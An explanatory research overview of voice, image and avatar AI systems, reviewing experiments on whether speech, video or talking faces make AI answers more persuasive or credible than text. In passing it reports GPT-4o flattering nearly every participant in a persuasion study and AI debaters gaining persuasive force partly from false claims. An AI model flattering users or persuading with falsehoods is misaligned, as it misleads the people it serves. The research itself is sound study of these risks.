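# Voice and Image AI: Persuasion, False Credibility and the Impression of Social Presence

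## What changes when an AI system can speak, listen, see and show pictures?

Voice and image AI systems take in or produce speech, pictures and video as well as text. The best known are general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which people can talk to, show photographs to and ask for illustrations. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice conversation or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Researchers call the form of a message, whether text, speech, still image or video, its modality. A cross-modal effect occurs when people judge the same content differently because its modality changed.

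An AI assistant might say, "Antibiotics will help you get over the flu faster." This is false, because viruses cause flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. The assistant could print the sentence on a phone screen, speak it in a warm, unhurried voice less than half a second after the user's question ends, or show it beside a realistic picture of a doctor handing a box of capsules to a patient in bed. Neither the voice nor the picture adds evidence for the claim. Psychologists call such a picture a nonprobative image: it shows what a prescription might look like but gives no information about whether the drug works. However, a listener gets cues to confidence and mood that a reader does not, cannot glance back over the sentence, and may feel that somebody has just given advice. Experiments can test whether the voice or the picture changes what people believe or do, but the results depend a good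 deal on how the system works and what the experimenters measure.

### From a chain of models to a single network

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. A speech recognition model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model (a network trained to continue text) wrote a reply, and a speech synthesis model read the reply aloud. Only the transcript reached the language model, so it received the same words whether a question about antibiotics came from a frightened person with a shaking voice or from a bored student. OpenAI concedes that the chain could lose information between models and that its answers were slow and stilted.

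GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, processes all its inputs and outputs in one network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from everything before it. The pieces can be fragments of sound or of words. Because speech isn't converted to text along the way, the user's tone can influence the reply, and the reply can carry a tone of its own. GPT-4o responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at its quickest, about as fast as people answer each other.

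A network that generates sound directly has no fixed voice. During OpenAI's testing, GPT-4o in rare cases imitated the user's voice. The company trained the model to use only a few preset voices, created with actors, and added a separate classifier that blocks the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. The warm voice in the flu example is therefore a design choice and does not necessarily reflect the quality of the evidence.

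Pictures from the user go through a similar process. Typically, software cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes alongside the words of the question. The network can still give an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. If a user sends a photograph of a rash and asks "Is this shingles?", the network could guess from the question alone. An answer's dependence on the image or sound itself is called grounding.

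ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the single-model successor to the chain, still worked in turns. It waited for silence before replying, so a pause for thought or a passing lorry could trigger an answer too early. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, is a full-duplex voice model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another tool. It can also murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. It makes this sound because training made it likely at such moments, but users may well take it as a sign that the model is following, as they would with a person.

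GPT-Live also passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking until the result comes back. The same voice delivers both the quick replies and the researched ones, so a listener cannot reliably tell them apart by how they sound. Live speech also leaves little time for checking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), automatic checks run during the conversation and can redirect a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. By then the user may already have heard part of the sentence that triggered the check.

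### Generated pictures and talking faces

GPT-4o can make images with the same network that writes its text. Many other image generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. The resulting picture fits the description but isn't a photograph of a real event.

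Some recent generators complicate this account because they look things up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that lets the system reason and search the web while making a picture, and the September 2026 version, Images 2.5, made infographics more accurate. A generated chart of flu treatments might therefore be based on real data, while a generated photograph of a doctor with a box of capsules is based on nothing real, yet both look equally polished. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web. Video is developing in the same way, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that creates and edits video from any kind of input.

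An embodied agent is a conversational system with a face or body, and usually a voice. Builders commonly join a speech model to a video generator that draws the face in time with the sound. *UUBench* (2026), a test for full-duplex versions of such systems, surveys several designs, including LiveTalk, which links an audio language model to streaming video generation, and INFP, which animates the head and face from both participants' audio so that the face also moves while the other person is talking. A listening face is difficult to get right because the lips have to match the current sound, whereas a nod or a smile depends on what the other person has been saying for some time. *Beyond Monologue* (2026) proposes a method for balancing the two and a training dataset that keeps talking and listening on separate audio tracks.

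### What the products could do in late 2026

By then, ChatGPT Voice ran on an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists web search, memory and connected apps among the features. Users can type or attach images during a spoken conversation, and the words of each reply appear on screen as the voice speaks them. The Live option cannot take in live video or a shared screen, so users who want to point a phone camera at something must switch to the older Advanced option. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that companies can put GPT-Live-1 on telephone lines and set its tone, pace and style with written instructions.

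Google released Gemini 4 Live on December 2, 2026. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, the system's delay before the first sound is 0.39 seconds, less than a third of its predecessor's. Developers get more than 2,000 preset voices and a tool for custom voice replication, which lets them build a voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. OpenAI is more restrictive. ChatGPT users choose from predefined voices, and developers have to apply for a custom one.

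Google also sells a talking face called Live Avatar, which combines real-time video generation with a speech model and matches lips and expressions to speech in 97 languages. McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*, mentions that it can check a guest into a hotel in the background while talking about something else. Only business subscribers can deploy it. Customers of a hotel or an insurer may therefore see a generated person on screen, while someone who asks ChatGPT about flu from bed gets a voice and running text but no face.

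### Believing, being persuaded, trusting and feeling company

Experiments on these systems measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Belief is the judgement that a statement is true, which researchers can test by asking people whether, for example, antibiotics shorten flu. Persuasion is a measured change in attitude, intention or behaviour. Researchers might check whether, after the conversation, a person plans to ask a doctor for antibiotics or actually does so. Trust in the source is how knowledgeable and honest people think the assistant is. Social presence is the feeling of dealing with another person rather than a device, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The word credibility covers both belief in a statement and trust in its source, whether or not either is accurate.

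Four people with flu who have read the antibiotics sentence might respond differently when they hear it in the warm voice. Amir comes to believe it, but he avoids pills whenever he can and doesn't plan to ask for antibiotics. Beth doubts the sentence as much as before, but the encouraging tone leads her to request a prescription just in case. Carla rejects the sentence as a slip because her doctor corrected this same mistake last winter, but the composed delivery raises her opinion of the assistant's competence. Dev doesn't change his mind about anything, including the assistant's competence, but he feels that someone kept him company and says goodnight to the assistant.

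A question about beliefs would identify Amir but miss Beth, the only one of the four to seek a drug she does not need. A presence questionnaire would identify only Dev. The outcomes may influence one another. For example, a sense of company might make people more trusting over time, but a study has to measure both to show this.

### Telling true from false, and the readiness to say "true"

People can accept more false statements because they have become worse at telling true from false (discrimination) or because they have become readier to answer "true" to everything (response bias). Signal detection theory, a statistical framework from psychology, separates the two using H, the rate at which people answer "true" to true items, and F, the rate at which they answer "true" to false ones. Discrimination is d' = z(H) − z(F), and response bias is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, where z converts a proportion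 into a distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that people cannot tell the items apart, and a negative c means that they lean towards "true". In an invented example, readers of plain text accept 70% of true health claims and 30% of false ones, which gives a d' of 1.05 and a c of 0. With pictures added, they accept 80% and 42%, so d' is almost unchanged at 1.04 while c falls to −0.32. Listeners to a spoken version accept 58% and 42%, so c stays at 0 and d' drops to 0.40. Belief in false claims rises by 12 percentage points in both cases, but the pictures make people readier to accept any claim, while the speech makes them worse at telling true from false. A general warning to be sceptical might offset the effect of the pictures, though people would also reject some true claims, and it would not restore the discrimination lost with speech. If an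 experiment shows people only false claims, researchers cannot measure H and so cannot tell which change occurred. The same formulas apply to judgements of real and fake voices or faces, with "real" in place of "true".

### The problem of bundled changes

Suppose an experiment finds that more people believe the flu sentence when an avatar delivers it than when they read it. The voice, the face or the slower pace may be responsible. The wording may be responsible too, because systems often phrase spoken answers differently from written ones. In OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to another model, the instruction to that model is "Reply in two short spoken sentences". An answer that short may leave out a qualification that a written answer might include, such as that a doctor may prescribe antibiotics if a bacterial infection follows the flu.

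Commercial products change even more things at once. A ChatGPT user who switches from typing to Live loses any preset personality they had chosen, and the model that writes the reply may also change. Because the reply also appears as text, the user reads and listens at the same time, so Live is a poor stand-in for speech alone. OpenAI's own evaluation has a similar problem. People strongly preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, but OpenAI had changed the turn-taking, connected a stronger model in the background and remastered the voices. The result is good evidence that people preferred the new version as a whole, but it gives little indication of how much any one change contributed.

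The standard remedy is to keep the words the same and change one thing at a time. An experimenter can present a script to separate groups as text, as speech, as speech with a still portrait and as speech with a moving face. The difference between the text and speech groups estimates the effect of the voice, and the difference between the still and moving portrait groups estimates the effect of the movement. A careful study uses several voices, because an effect found with one might not appear with another. ChatGPT's menu, for example, describes a voice called Spruce as "calm and affirming" and another, Ember, as "confident and optimistic". Timing is also hard to control, because most people read faster than an assistant talks. An experimenter can slow the text to the speed of speech, but people rarely read that way in ordinary life.

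Developers face a version of this trade-off when they test their own models. To evaluate GPT-4o by voice, OpenAI converted existing written test questions into synthetic speech. This let it reuse old tests and keep the questions constant, but most of the tests scored only the words of the reply, not how it sounded. OpenAI also cautions that synthetic questions may not capture the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use.

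A fixed script also removes the back-and-forth that full-duplex models are built for. In a free conversation, the content varies because people talk differently to different systems. The technology chief of Yelp, a business review company that uses GPT-Live-1 to answer restaurants' telephones, told OpenAI that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Fuller questions are likely to draw different answers. A regulator deciding whether a voice product is safe may care most about the combined effect of all these changes, while a designer who wants to know whether a less warm voice would help needs the controlled experiment.

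## Does a voice or a face make an AI system more persuasive than text?

Some of the best-controlled evidence on this question comes from recordings of people rather than from AI systems. For *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) collected 72 short clips and randomly selected several for each of 7,609 Americans. Forty-eight were professional political ads on topics like climate change and the minimum wage, and 24 were popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned the person to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing. When the message was Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, viewers and readers rated how strongly they believed that he had actually said it. Everyone, including those who had received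 nothing, rated how much they agreed with him.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the ads and 0.28 for the Covid-19 clips, but it raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. Someone at the middle of the transcript group would move up to about the 60th percentile on belief, but only to the 53rd or 54th on agreement. Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage on agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief, and age, party and political knowledge made little difference. In the ads experiment, the transcripts raised agreement by 0.07 standard deviations compared with no message, so the sound and pictures added about as much as the words.

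Wittenberg and colleagues note that their comparison may overstate video's advantage over text, because an annotated transcript is duller than a news article or an opinion piece. The experiment could also understate video's effect online, because it assigned people to a message they might otherwise have scrolled past. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may catch people's attention in a news feed more than text does. A clip that is barely more persuasive per viewer could then change more minds because more people watch it.

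AI-generated video has so far not been more persuasive than long text. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment (one planned and recorded in advance) on attitudes to foreign policy. Participants received the same kind of scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text. The researchers expected the video to stir the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions beat the short one on every measure except attentiveness, which suggests that the amount of content mattered more than whether it was presented as video.

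### Conversations with a voice

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive it was in recorded clips and in conversations, where it can answer objections. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race and measured shifts in their hypothetical party preferences. Some participants listened to a clip voiced by GPT-4o or a human, and others talked with GPT-4o or another person. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

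OpenAI classified GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium. These ratings don't show that the voice is less persuasive than the text, because the company used a different test for each and nobody received the same argument in both forms. The text test compared articles and chatbots by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics, and the AI versions did better in three of twelve cases. The results are also for a model from August 2024, well before full-duplex assistants reached the public.

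More recent work shows that people can change their minds while talking to an AI system. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their own views instead. The researchers gave the model one of these positions or no position, and never told it to persuade. Both positions moved opinions in their direction, the pro-feminist one more strongly, and the version without a position also moved people towards feminism. The model flattered and accommodated almost everyone, but this behaviour was associated only with how people experienced the conversation, not with opinion change. The system connected GPT-4o to a separate speech model. Because there was no text group, the experiment cannot show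 how much the voice contributed.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 persuades people by text and by audio. Thirty-two people exchanged four rounds of text with the model and 24 exchanged four rounds of audio. Both groups changed their views significantly more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic with it. The results show that GPT-5 can persuade in either form, but the groups were too small to show which is more persuasive, and the audio group could also read a transcript on screen.

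Marketing researchers have compared voice and text directly, with conflicting results. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen and colleagues (2022) assigned 450 people to a text assistant, a voice assistant, or a voice assistant that also displayed the conversation in writing. They thought a voice might suppress persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that somebody is trying to persuade them, which in theory leads people to resist. The warnings for text chatbots in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) are based on the same idea. Ischen's team reasoned that a voice would seem more human and that listening takes effort people could otherwise spend on scrutiny.

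Participants found the text assistant more human-like than either voice version, and this impression improved their attitude to the brand and increased their intention to buy. Listening took more effort than reading, and this effort increased persuasion knowledge, possibly because an assistant that is tiring to follow reminds people that they are dealing with a sales tool. The study appeared in December 2022, before products like ChatGPT Voice existed, so its participants heard an older generation of voice assistant.

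The quality of the voice may explain part of the conflict. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld and colleagues, 2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody (stress, melody and rhythm) fitted what the user already knew. For example, if a customer has just asked for a light camera, fitting prosody would stress the number of grams, not the word "weighs". The voice with fitting prosody produced a more positive attitude to the brand than text did. The researchers attributed this advantage to the impression that the agent was human-like and was speaking to the customer personally.

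A synthetic voice seems to help only above a certain quality, and below that it may be worse than no voice. Models that generate words and sound in one network should reach that quality more often than older systems that chain separate models together, because they can fit the emphasis to the conversation. Neither of these marketing experiments tested whether they do.

### Adding a face

The clearest success for a talking face comes from an MIT Media Lab study. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four spoken avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The five conversation groups discussed sustainability for at least five minutes. Before and after, everyone completed a simulated shopping task with four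 pairs of products, such as two shampoos at the same price, one with less packaging than the other. The score was the number of low-packaging choices out of four.

All four avatars raised this score more than the chatbot did. The adjusted difference was 0.40 of a product for the unnamed woman and 0.60 for the Thunberg simulation, and the avatars did not differ significantly from one another. No group pledged significantly more of its bonus to a climate cause than the group without a conversation, or became more willing to share climate information or more supportive of climate policy. Only the whale improved general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. When 287 people returned about two months later, only those assigned to the whale still made significantly more sustainable choices than the control group. They had been able to talk to the whale again in the meantime, so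 the result does not show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months.

The fairest comparison in this experiment is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, which shared a neutral character, a topic and a set of environmental facts. But the woman added a face, a voice and spoken interaction all at once, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say they cannot separate the effects of these. The spoken sessions also ran on a service from the speech company ElevenLabs, while an Anthropic model wrote the chatbot's typed replies under parallel instructions. The chatbot was also a weak point of comparison, because after adjustment for starting scores, people who used it made no more sustainable choices than people who had talked to nobody.

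An earlier trial from the same laboratory did not find an advantage for a face. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 92 people talked for about seven minutes with a simulation of themselves several decades older. The simulation, which used Anthropic's Claude 4, appeared as a text chatbot, a voice, or an artificially aged face that moved and spoke. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions of the simulation strengthened people's hope, motivation and sense of connection with their future selves. Ratings of how vividly people could picture those selves rose by 1.08 points with the face, 0.88 with the voice alone and 0.86 with text, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

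That is only limited evidence that the formats work equally well. With about 23 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations between two formats, roughly eight times the effect of video on attitudes in the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. The format also changed what people discussed, with text users talking more about career planning and people who heard a voice or saw a face tending towards personal reflection. Feeling close to one's future self is a different outcome from agreeing with a policy or choosing a shampoo, so the trial doesn't contradict the later experiment with the whale.

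### Why typed AI persuades so well

AI systems are already very persuasive in text, so any advantage of voice has to be measured against a high baseline. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, using models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In most of these conversations, an AI system or a human tried to change someone's view of a British policy issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers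 raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems appear to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they gave more information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, so false claims seem to have helped too.

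Participants rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more human-like, yet it persuaded them less. This counts against the idea that seeming human makes a system persuasive, at least for political arguments. The evidence for the information account also has a weakness, since the restriction changed the length of the replies, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once. Still, it suggests why the chatbot in the avatar experiment had so little effect. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had instructed all their agents to keep their turns short, to mention a comparison between refills and bottles at most once, and otherwise to give figures only on request.

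### Ten minutes of speech and ten minutes of reading

Speech limits how much information an AI system can deliver. A rough illustration assumes that people read 240 words a minute and that a voice speaks 180, a pace that *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) cites as the best for recall. It also assumes one checkable claim every 50 words, which is close to the rate of the unrestricted AI in the typed debates. At those rates, a reader would receive about 4.8 claims a minute and a listener about 3.6.

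Conversation also takes up time because the user has to contribute. The typed conversation in the table is based on the pace in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about six and a half AI replies of 294 words each in 14 minutes. The spoken conversation is based on the study by Frantzi and colleagues, in which conversations averaged about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, and assumes that the AI did two thirds of the talking.

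| Ten minutes of | Words from the AI | Checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted reading | 2,400 | 48 |
| Uninterrupted speech | 1,800 | 36 |
| Typed conversation | 1,370 | 27 |
| Spoken conversation | 840 | 17 |

On these assumptions, a spoken conversation contains almost 40% fewer claims than a typed one. In the typed debates, the increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If the same relationship held for speech, going from 27 claims to 17 would reduce the effect by a little under 2 points, out of a total of about 14. A voice could make up for this by holding people's attention better, since many readers skim a 294-word reply and some stop halfway. Speech could therefore still be as persuasive as text under the information account, but a voice assistant that talks at length and cites many facts should persuade more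 than one whose developer limits it to a couple of short sentences.

On the telephone, an AI system would also lose most of its advantage over people in how much it can say. The debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, but most people can talk several times faster, and the AI system would have to speak at a pace that a listener can follow. This would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's spoken conversations were less persuasive than human ones. A weaker model or a less convincing voice could explain the finding equally well, and nobody has repeated the expert debates in speech.

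### The choice of voice and the speed of a word

A company that uses a speaking system can choose its voice for the effect on customers. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, examined this choice in five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot phone calls. No voice was best everywhere. Affirmative statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing, and both gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call took place at a weekend.

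Everyone in these experiments received a phone call, so the experiments cannot show whether speech is more persuasive than text. They do confirm that researchers need to test several voices. A researcher who tested only a stern voice might reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested only a flirtatious voice, even with the same script and customers.

Speech can also emphasise one option over another, as a website can by making one button brighter. Leschanowsky and colleagues studied this in requests for permission to use personal data, starting with a comparison of voice and text. They had 343 people in the UK read or hear a request from an imaginary app. People were less willing to accept the spoken request than the written one when it was moderately intrusive, for example when the app wanted a phone number and a pick-up address, would share them with other European companies and would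 delete them after six months. The researchers found no reliable difference for much milder or much more intrusive requests. Some listeners said they wanted to see the terms in writing, and one commented that the AI voice did not inspire confidence.

In the second experiment, 594 people heard a request that ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". For some of them, the researchers made one of these two words 20% faster. They expected the slower word to stand out and attract more choices, so that a fast "Decline" would increase acceptance and a fast "Accept" would reduce it. For the request of medium intrusiveness, 39.7% of people accepted at normal speed, 44.3% after a fast "Decline" and 55.8% after a fast "Accept". The increase after a fast "Accept" was the opposite of what they had predicted, but none of the differences was statistically significant at any single level of intrusiveness.

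Leschanowsky and colleagues found an effect only when they combined the two altered versions and compared them with the normal one across all requests. The odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high for the altered versions, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the earlier results and recommend interpreting it with caution. The finding is not yet good evidence that a company could obtain consent by speeding up a word, but it is worth following up, especially because people who heard an altered version did not rate the speed of the words as more important to their decision.

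### Why the results disagree, and how to settle the question

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the text that voices and faces were compared with. An avatar might be more persuasive than a chatbot that offers few facts, but less persuasive than a text system that makes 37 claims in a conversation. Differences in length can also distort the comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared text conversations of up to 500 seconds with videos of human advocates that lasted 30 or 43 seconds. This is a sensible way to compare a chatbot with a typical campaign ad, but any difference in persuasion could come from the extra time, the interaction or the content rather than the medium.

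The choice of outcome matters just as much. The effect of GPT-4o's voice on party preferences was gone within a week, while *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier text study led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the same model's immediate effect remained after a month. This gap may be due to the different outcomes rather than to the voice, because the text study measured opinions on particular British political issues, and people usually hold on to a party more firmly than to a view on one policy. Typed persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

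The same experiment can find an effect on one outcome and not on another. The MIT avatars appeared persuasive in the shopping task but ineffective when judged by donations. A conversation about packaging may well influence a person's choice between two packages a few minutes later without changing their views on climate policy.

A better experiment would combine free conversation with the stepwise comparison of text, voice, still portrait and moving face. A single language model would write every reply, and software would randomly assign each participant to one of those four formats or to slowed text, which would control for pace. Within each format, half the participants would get replies full of facts and half would get equally long replies with few facts. If speech is less persuasive only because it carries less information, the gap between voice and text should disappear when both contain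 the same number of claims. A remaining gap would suggest that the voice itself affects persuasion.

All participants would also have to communicate in the same way, either by typing or by speaking. In the MIT experiment, people who met an avatar spoke, while chatbot users typed, and saying an opinion aloud might strengthen or weaken it. The researchers would also need to measure persuasion knowledge, record a real decision as well as ratings on an opinion scale, and follow up at least a month later.

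The experiment would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. If a voice shifted attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as video did in 2021, researchers would need about 1,570 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring attitudes both before and after the conversation would reduce this to about 570, if the two measurements correlate at 0.8. Testing five formats would then require about 2,850 participants. By comparison, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 for its voice test in 2024.

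## Do spoken answers seem more credible than written ones?

Wittenberg and colleagues found that video raised belief that an event had happened about three times as much as it raised agreement with the speaker. Voice might therefore matter more for credibility than for persuasion. Much of the evidence comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a media research institute in Tübingen, Germany. Its researchers have studied smart speakers, which answer questions aloud through assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

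Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. Each person either read six short answers, presented as results from a new search engine called Yoursearch, or heard Alexa's voice read the same words, presented as a new smart speaker with the same name. The questions covered health risks, plain facts such as the number of bones in the human body, and practical advice. Three of the six answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. The answers credited a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. After each answer, participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate the information was on a seven-point scale.

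Listeners rated the answers slightly more credible than readers did, 5.66 versus 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 versus 5.54 in the second. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the advantage came from the false answers.

| Average credibility (1 to 7) | Accurate answers | False answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
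| Experiment 1, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

The voice therefore mainly made people worse at telling true answers from false ones, rather than more willing to believe everything. Readers were also lenient, rating even the false answers above 5 out of 7 on average.

### A voice agent, a chatbot and an encyclopedia page

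Unlike a search result, a smart speaker talks and seems to be replying to somebody. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) also tested a format that seems to reply but doesn't talk. In two preregistered experiments, they showed 1,222 people general-knowledge answers as a Wikipedia page, a recording of ChatGPT typing a reply, or a video of Alexa speaking. The wording was identical across formats. Half of the answers contained errors, including contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject.

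In the first experiment, format accounted for 11% of the variation in credibility ratings that remained after setting aside the variation explained by other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.11). The accuracy of the answers accounted for 22% by the same measure. In the second experiment, the figures were 3% for format and 6% for accuracy. People rated Alexa's answers as more credible than the encyclopedia's in both experiments, but more credible than ChatGPT's only in the first.

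Format also affected how well people distinguished accurate answers from flawed ones (partial eta squared for the interaction of format and accuracy was 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second). Listeners did this less well than encyclopedia readers in both experiments. Readers of the typed chat did about as well as encyclopedia readers in the first experiment but worse in the second, where they were not significantly better than listeners. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and a conversational format each make errors harder to detect.

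One of the flawed passages listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of people with the condition don't have the typical symptoms. Utz writes in *Hearing or Reading* that people recognised contradictions like this less often in speech than in text. But the researchers did not count how many listeners or readers noticed them. They inferred poorer detection from the smaller gap between listeners' ratings of accurate and flawed answers, and a person might notice a contradiction but still find the rest of the passage believable.

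When asked how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest and did not distinguish significantly between voice agents and chatbots, even though they had just given the encyclopedia's answers the lowest credibility ratings. Brand names do not explain this, because removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference in the second experiment. Asking people whether they trust voice assistants could therefore fail to show how readily they believe a particular answer.

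Text conversations can also make false statements seem more credible. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared the same health texts in these three formats. Overall, people found the chatbot version no more credible than the article, but they found false texts more credible when they seemed to come from a chatbot. They rated the discussion forum, where the speakers appeared to be human, the most credible.

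### Adding a voice to text, and the word "I"

A voice can also raise credibility when people have the text in front of them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans clicked on 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received replies from what looked like a language model. Some only read the replies, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them. Each reply began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

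People who heard the voice rated the information as more accurate. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The use of "I" mattered only for some topics. It led people to rate information about medication as more accurate but information about careers as less accurate. The researchers suggest that "I" may sound like an expert when the topic is medication and like someone giving a personal opinion when it is careers.

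Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of these participants by age in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. The voice raised accuracy ratings to a similar degree in all four generations, from Gen Z to the baby boomers, with an odds ratio of 1.12. If half of the readers would call an answer at least "mostly accurate", between 53% and 56% of listeners would, depending on how one interprets the researchers' coding of the two groups. The effect is small, and the new analysis is not a replication because it uses the same data.

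### Explanations and forecasts read aloud

Ratings do not show whether people would act on a wrong answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged 40 answers from a question-answering system, about half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers assigned 75 workers to each of seven versions of the task. Some heard only the answer, or the answer and the system's confidence in it, while others also heard or read evidence from Wikipedia.

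When the evidence was a single sentence, listeners did about as well as readers. They made the right decision 75.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for readers, and accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 32%. A paragraph of evidence helped readers, who were right 77.6% of the time and accepted only 30% of the wrong answers. Listeners who heard the paragraph were right only 70.4% of the time, not significantly more often than those who heard just the answer and the confidence score. Nearly 65% of them found the paragraph too long, while more than 85% of readers found its length right.

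Most of the mistakes, whether people listened or read, involved evidence that seemed plausible but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and cited a sentence about his birth name and religious order that did not mention adoption.

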